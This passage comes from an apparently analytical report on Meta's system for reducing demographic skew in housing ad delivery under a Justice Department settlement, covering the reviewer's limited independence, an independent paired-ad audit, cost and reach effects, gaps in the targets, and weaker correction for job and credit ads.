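Meta beat every target. An outsider could compare these numbers with a standard fixed in advance, which isn't possible with a list of deleted features. But even the final targets allowed nearly one ad in five to have a racial variance above 10%.

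The reviewer's independence was also limited. Meta proposed Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid its fees. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and matched Meta's figures exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse had no individual-level data from the period, so it tested Meta's process on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to the probability cut-off for assigning someone to a racial group using BISG, and accepted Meta's cut-off of 50% as standard practice.

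Imana and colleagues ran a more independent check using 36 pairs of identical ads, with one copy in each pair labelled as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were actually for other things, such as golf and a hair product, to avoid breaking Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average results of the ads that used the system, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. Still, the improvement was large and consistent.

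With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared. The targets allow this because they limit only the difference between audiences.

They leave other gaps as well. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives men and women equal shares of impressions, although far more men have seen it. Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally, however many impressions it gets. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the 19% of ads allowed to miss the 10% target for race could account for 79% of all impressions if they were the largest ads. They did not find that Meta had exploited this, and they recommended that the reviewer check.

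Meta extended the system to American job and credit ads in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), but the settlement's targets do not apply to those ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, Black users made up 43% to 44% of its audience. With a job or credit label, they made up 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. This test used one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta corrected ads much less where it had no binding target.

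The settlement's term was set to end on 27 June 2026, and Meta is not required to run the system or report results after the term ends. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer. The latest covers the period to August 2024, so the page has no results for the final 22 months of the term.
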